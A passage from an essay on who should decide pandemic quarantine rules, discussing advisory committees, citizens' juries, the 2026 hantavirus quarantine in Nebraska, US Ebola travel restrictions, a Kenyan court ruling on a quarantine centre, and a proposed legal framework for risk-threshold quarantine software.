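Scotland's COVID-19 advisory group included epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists, but nobody with direct expertise in ethics or health economics. Hallett thought such experts would probably have added useful evidence and context. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that including every possible representative group would leave less opportunity to debate the science. This is a reason to keep committees small, but adding one ethicist wouldn't make a committee unmanageable.

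Britain's health department had a Moral and Ethical Advisory Group, which could advise but not decide. An ethicist can show a minister that an age limit needs a justification that a risk score doesn't supply, or that minimising deaths and minimising lost years of life lead to different rules. But she has no special authority to choose between these aims for everybody else. A sensible compromise would be for a committee to publish its objections to a draft rule and the minister to answer them in writing.

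Such choices can also be examined by citizens' juries, small groups selected to resemble the population, which question expert witnesses and deliberate before making recommendations. In spring 2021, England's National Data Guardian, the NHS technology unit NHSX and a health research centre in Manchester commissioned three juries on the use of patient data in the pandemic. Each had 18 members, who met online over eight days. They examined three schemes introduced under emergency rules. One gave clinicians access to more of a patient's record, another pooled data for planning, and a third, OpenSAFELY, let researchers analyse GP records without taking copies away.

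The jurors largely supported the decision to introduce the schemes, and they trusted OpenSAFELY most because they considered it the most secure and transparent. But they didn't want the government to extend emergency arrangements quietly. They preferred to have an independent body of experts and lay people decide what happened to the schemes afterwards.

That preference makes sense for data, where a major fear is that the government itself will misuse it. It is less convincing for deciding how much weight to give a worker's lost wages, because every option hurts somebody and the losers should be able to vote against whoever chose it. The juries also considered data sharing, not confinement, and they met about a year after the schemes began. A jury is too slow to respond to a new variant, but in a quiet year it could spend eight days considering how many days at home are justified to prevent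 one infection. Its range of answers would give ministers a better starting point than a guess.

### Two quarantine orders in Nebraska

Governments used these powers again in 2026, during outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola. News reports on the measures describe no role for AI, so these cases concern human authority.

In early May, the US government flew 18 passengers from the cruise ship MV Hondius to a quarantine unit in Nebraska. They had been exposed to the Andes virus, a hantavirus that can spread between people and had killed three passengers. Officials described the stay as voluntary. NPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026) reports that when Angela Perryman and at least one other passenger tried to leave on 18 May, they received orders to stay until the end of the month. It was only the second time in about half a century that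 the federal government had issued mandatory quarantine orders.

*US health officials order quarantine for 2 passengers from cruise ship* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, signed the orders. The other 16 passengers had little more choice, because officials told them they would receive orders too if they didn't stay voluntarily, according to *American passenger on hantavirus-hit cruise feels ‘blindsided’ and ‘misled’* (Goodman and Giuliani Hoffman, 2026). Yet almost two dozen people who had left the ship earlier were at home, where local health departments monitored them.

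At first, legal experts disagreed about the orders. Lawrence Gostin, who helped shape the federal quarantine rules, thought the evidence for the CDC was very strong because Perryman had clearly been exposed to a dangerous virus. James Hodge, another professor of public health law, thought she might have a good case, since the government hadn't shown that she would break a quarantine at home.

The CDC later extended the quarantine to 21 June, the end of the virus's 42-day incubation period. It let passengers go home if their states agreed to daily checks and round-the-clock oversight, and ten left on those terms. Florida refused the terms and proposed a daily telehealth check for Perryman instead. *RFK Jr. orders passenger from hantavirus-stricken cruise to remain in quarantine* (McPhillips, 2026) describes the medical review Perryman requested. The reviewer, Michael Bell of the CDC, concluded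 that Florida's plan was adequate and that the federal conditions weren't the least restrictive available. He recommended letting her finish her quarantine at home if Florida took responsibility for monitoring her and had a plan for hospital care.

On 15 June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered Perryman to stay in quarantine. He did not explain in the order why she was still a threat, according to Associated Press' *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine* (2026). His department said the virus killed 40% of those it infected and that Florida had not offered proper monitoring. An official added that she had no home in Florida and planned to stay in an Airbnb, according to Straight Arrow's *Woman exposed to hantavirus wants to go home*. Perryman told CNN she had spent $4,000 renting a house there to keep away from other people.

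The fatality rate matters because, in the threshold formula, a deadlier virus raises H, the harm averted by restricting an infected person, so even a small chance of infection can justify quarantine. But Bell had not proposed ending the quarantine. The dispute was about whether confinement in Nebraska would prevent enough infections beyond what monitoring at home would prevent to justify the extra burden. A high fatality rate doesn't show that the stricter measure would prevent any additional infections. By then Gostin was calling the decision "an egregious violation" of her rights.

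He also objected that the official who issues an order shouldn't rule on it, and said Kennedy had reviewed his own order. Bhattacharya actually signed the original order, but he worked under Kennedy, so the department was still reviewing its own order. The last eight passengers left Nebraska after the full 42 days, according to ABC News' *Quarantine comes to an end* (2026).

### What review the law provides

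According to Becker's *CDC orders M/V Hondius passengers to stay in quarantine*, the orders rested on the Public Health Service Act. Under federal regulations from 2017, the CDC has to reassess a quarantine order within 72 hours, and the person may then request a medical review. The reviewer considers whether a less restrictive measure would work but only makes a recommendation. The person can also ask a federal court for habeas corpus, which requires the government to justify the detention, but if the court takes a month, most of a 42-day quarantine will already be over.

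Perryman's review failed, unusually, because Bell had no authority to change the order. Bell had the time, information and competence that the officer with four hundred orders lacked. He found the order too restrictive and said so.

Under English law, a local authority that wants to confine one person normally applies to a magistrate first, who can order up to 28 days at a time. During COVID-19, ministers also used regulations to restrict millions of people without a magistrate hearing each case. Courts could not have heard them all. Requiring a judge's approval would be more practical when officials want to hold someone in a facility, where the burden is heaviest and the cases are few.

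### Ebola and the rules on travel

On the day Perryman received her first order, the CDC also restricted entry because of an Ebola outbreak. Lotshaw (2026) reports that the rule applied to people without US passports who had been in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo or South Sudan in the previous three weeks. The government also stopped Americans who caught Ebola abroad from coming home for treatment and sent them to Europe, according to NPR's *White House response to hantavirus and Ebola contrasts with COVID criticisms*.

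A traveller's risk of infection relates to where they have recently been, not to their nationality. A Congolese nurse and an American nurse who worked on the same ward last week would pose the same risk, but the rule would have kept out only the Congolese nurse. A flight to the US had to divert to Montréal after officials refused entry to a Congolese passenger. The border researchers who described the case in The Conversation argue that singling out travellers by nationality makes little sense epidemiologically and can fuel racism.

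Robert Redfield, who ran the CDC during Donald Trump's first term, told NPR that the travel ban was reasonable, but that sick Americans should be able to return because their survival depends on good care. The health department called the restrictions targeted. Martin Cetron, a former director of the CDC's quarantine division, warned that bans can lead people to evade the authorities. If travellers hide where they have been, officials lose the information they need to monitor them. Gostin and others feared that countries would also delay reporting outbreaks, a risk that automatic border closures share.

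The International Health Regulations let a state adopt stricter travel measures than WHO recommends if it bases them on scientific principles, the available evidence and WHO's advice. The measures must be no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well, and the state must notify WHO within 48 hours of introducing them. It must also review them within three months, and a country they affect may request consultations. WHO can ask a government to reconsider but can't overrule it.

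The amended Regulations keep this arrangement. They also require WHO, when making its own recommendations, to consider the need to facilitate travel by health workers and people in life-threatening or humanitarian situations. The US rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they don't bind it. Even where they apply, they mainly require a government to give reasons, and that government still makes the moral decision.

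### The Kenyan ruling

The US planned to send Americans exposed to Ebola to a 50-bed facility at an air base in Laikipia, Kenya, instead of flying them home. It intended to give Kenya $13.5 million to prepare for Ebola. Residents feared that the facility would bring in the virus, and two people died when protests turned violent. The Law Society of Kenya and the Katiba Institute, a constitutional watchdog, went to court.

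On 26 November 2026 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had violated the constitution by allowing construction of a US-backed Ebola quarantine center without public participation. Justice Patricia Nyaundi barred further building or operations and gave the government 45 days to disclose its agreements with the US, according to ABC News' *US-backed Ebola quarantine center violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026). *US Ebola quarantine facility ordered to halt work amid deadly outbreak* (King, 2026) explains that the government must also disclose any health, environmental and security assessments. Nyaundi held that the government should have given the public a way to comment before it signed anything.

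The health minister, Aden Duale, had told parliament in June that the centre would protect both Kenyans and Americans. He asked where the government would treat Kenyans if every county refused to host isolation centres. This is the strongest objection to giving a local community the final say, because nearly everyone wants such a centre to be somewhere else. But the court required participation, which does not give the community a veto. Urgency was also a weak excuse for skipping hearings, because the court first suspended the work on 28 May and Kenya did not confirm its first Ebola case until 6 October, which left time for several weeks of them.

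The court suspended construction quickly but did not give its full ruling until six months later. The suspension had limited effect. Building continued, and the court found Duale in contempt. Residents reported military aircraft landing at the base, and a US-based humanitarian group said that some of its staff had been quarantined in Kenya.

The ruling concerned a building, but secret software contracts raise a similar problem. If a health ministry bought a quarantine tool without disclosing its rules or error rates, the people it might confine would have as little chance to object as the residents of Laikipia did.

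### One way to divide the authority

Suppose a country wants software to decide which contacts of infected people must stay at home. In a year without a pandemic, its parliament passes a law that allows quarantine only to prevent infection, replaces lost wages and forbids any other use of the data. A judge must approve confinement anywhere except at home. Ministers can activate these powers in an emergency, but the powers lapse after 90 days unless parliament renews them.

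When a pandemic begins, ministers publish their weights. If they set H at nine times R (the burden on an uninfected person), the threshold is a 10% risk of infection. The health agency runs the tool and publishes how many people it restricts and how many of them test positive. It also tests a sample of the people the tool clears.

Officers can cancel an order or grant an exception. The warehouse worker calls one of them about the wall, and another worker asks to attend his mother's funeral. If an officer refuses, a court hears the case within two days. If the court finds an order was wrong only for one person, it frees that person, but if it finds the rule itself unlawful, the agency has to stop applying it to everybody. Australia's benefits department failed to do this with Robodebt after losing at the tribunal.

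In a hypothetical emergency, a deadlier variant appears, and ministers decide that missing an infected contact is 19 times as bad as confining an uninfected one, up from nine times. The threshold for confinement falls from 10% to 5%, so contacts with a 6% risk of infection have to stay at home from the next morning. The change lapses after 14 days unless parliament approves it. Ministers also have to say whether the evidence or their values have changed. Scientists can check a claim that the variant kills more people, but if ministers have decided that confinement matters less, parliament and the voters should judge that decision.

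Approving rules in advance saves time only if they fit the disease. A parliament thinking of COVID-19 might cap quarantine at 14 days, which would be too short for a virus that can take 42 days to cause symptoms. It would be safer to tie the limit to the incubation period and have a judge review any long confinement. With a new disease, the agency may have no test and no basis for a risk score. Ministers would then have to use a cruder rule for a few weeks, and it would be more important for that rule to expire quickly.

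Suppose one group of scientists estimates that 4% of contacts are infected and another estimates 12%. If ministers think H is 30 times R, the threshold for quarantine is about 3%, and they should quarantine contacts whichever group is right. If they think H is five times R, the threshold is about 17%, and they should let contacts go to work. The disagreement affects the decision only if H is between about seven and 24 times R, a range that includes the ministers' figure of nine.

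A minister who finds both estimates equally credible can take the average, 8%, and leave contacts free. She should then publish both estimates and say that the decision was hers. She can also ask the agency to test a few hundred contacts, which may settle the matter within days. Advisers who merged the estimates into one figure before she saw them would have hidden from her that she had a choice to make and that cheap testing could improve it.

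This division of authority would make some government abuses harder. If officials had been required to report every manual change to a court registry, somebody independent could have noticed the 1,317 red codes given to bank depositors in Zhengzhou. A judge with the power to release Perryman could have acted on Bell's findings even if Kennedy disagreed. The expiry date helps too, because a government has to win a public vote to keep its powers.

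A government with a loyal majority can renew its pandemic powers, rewrite the law and appoint friendly judges. It can also ignore a court, as Kenya's did for a time. A country that worries about future governments should limit what a contact-tracing tool collects as well as who controls it, for example by keeping lists of contacts on people's phones.
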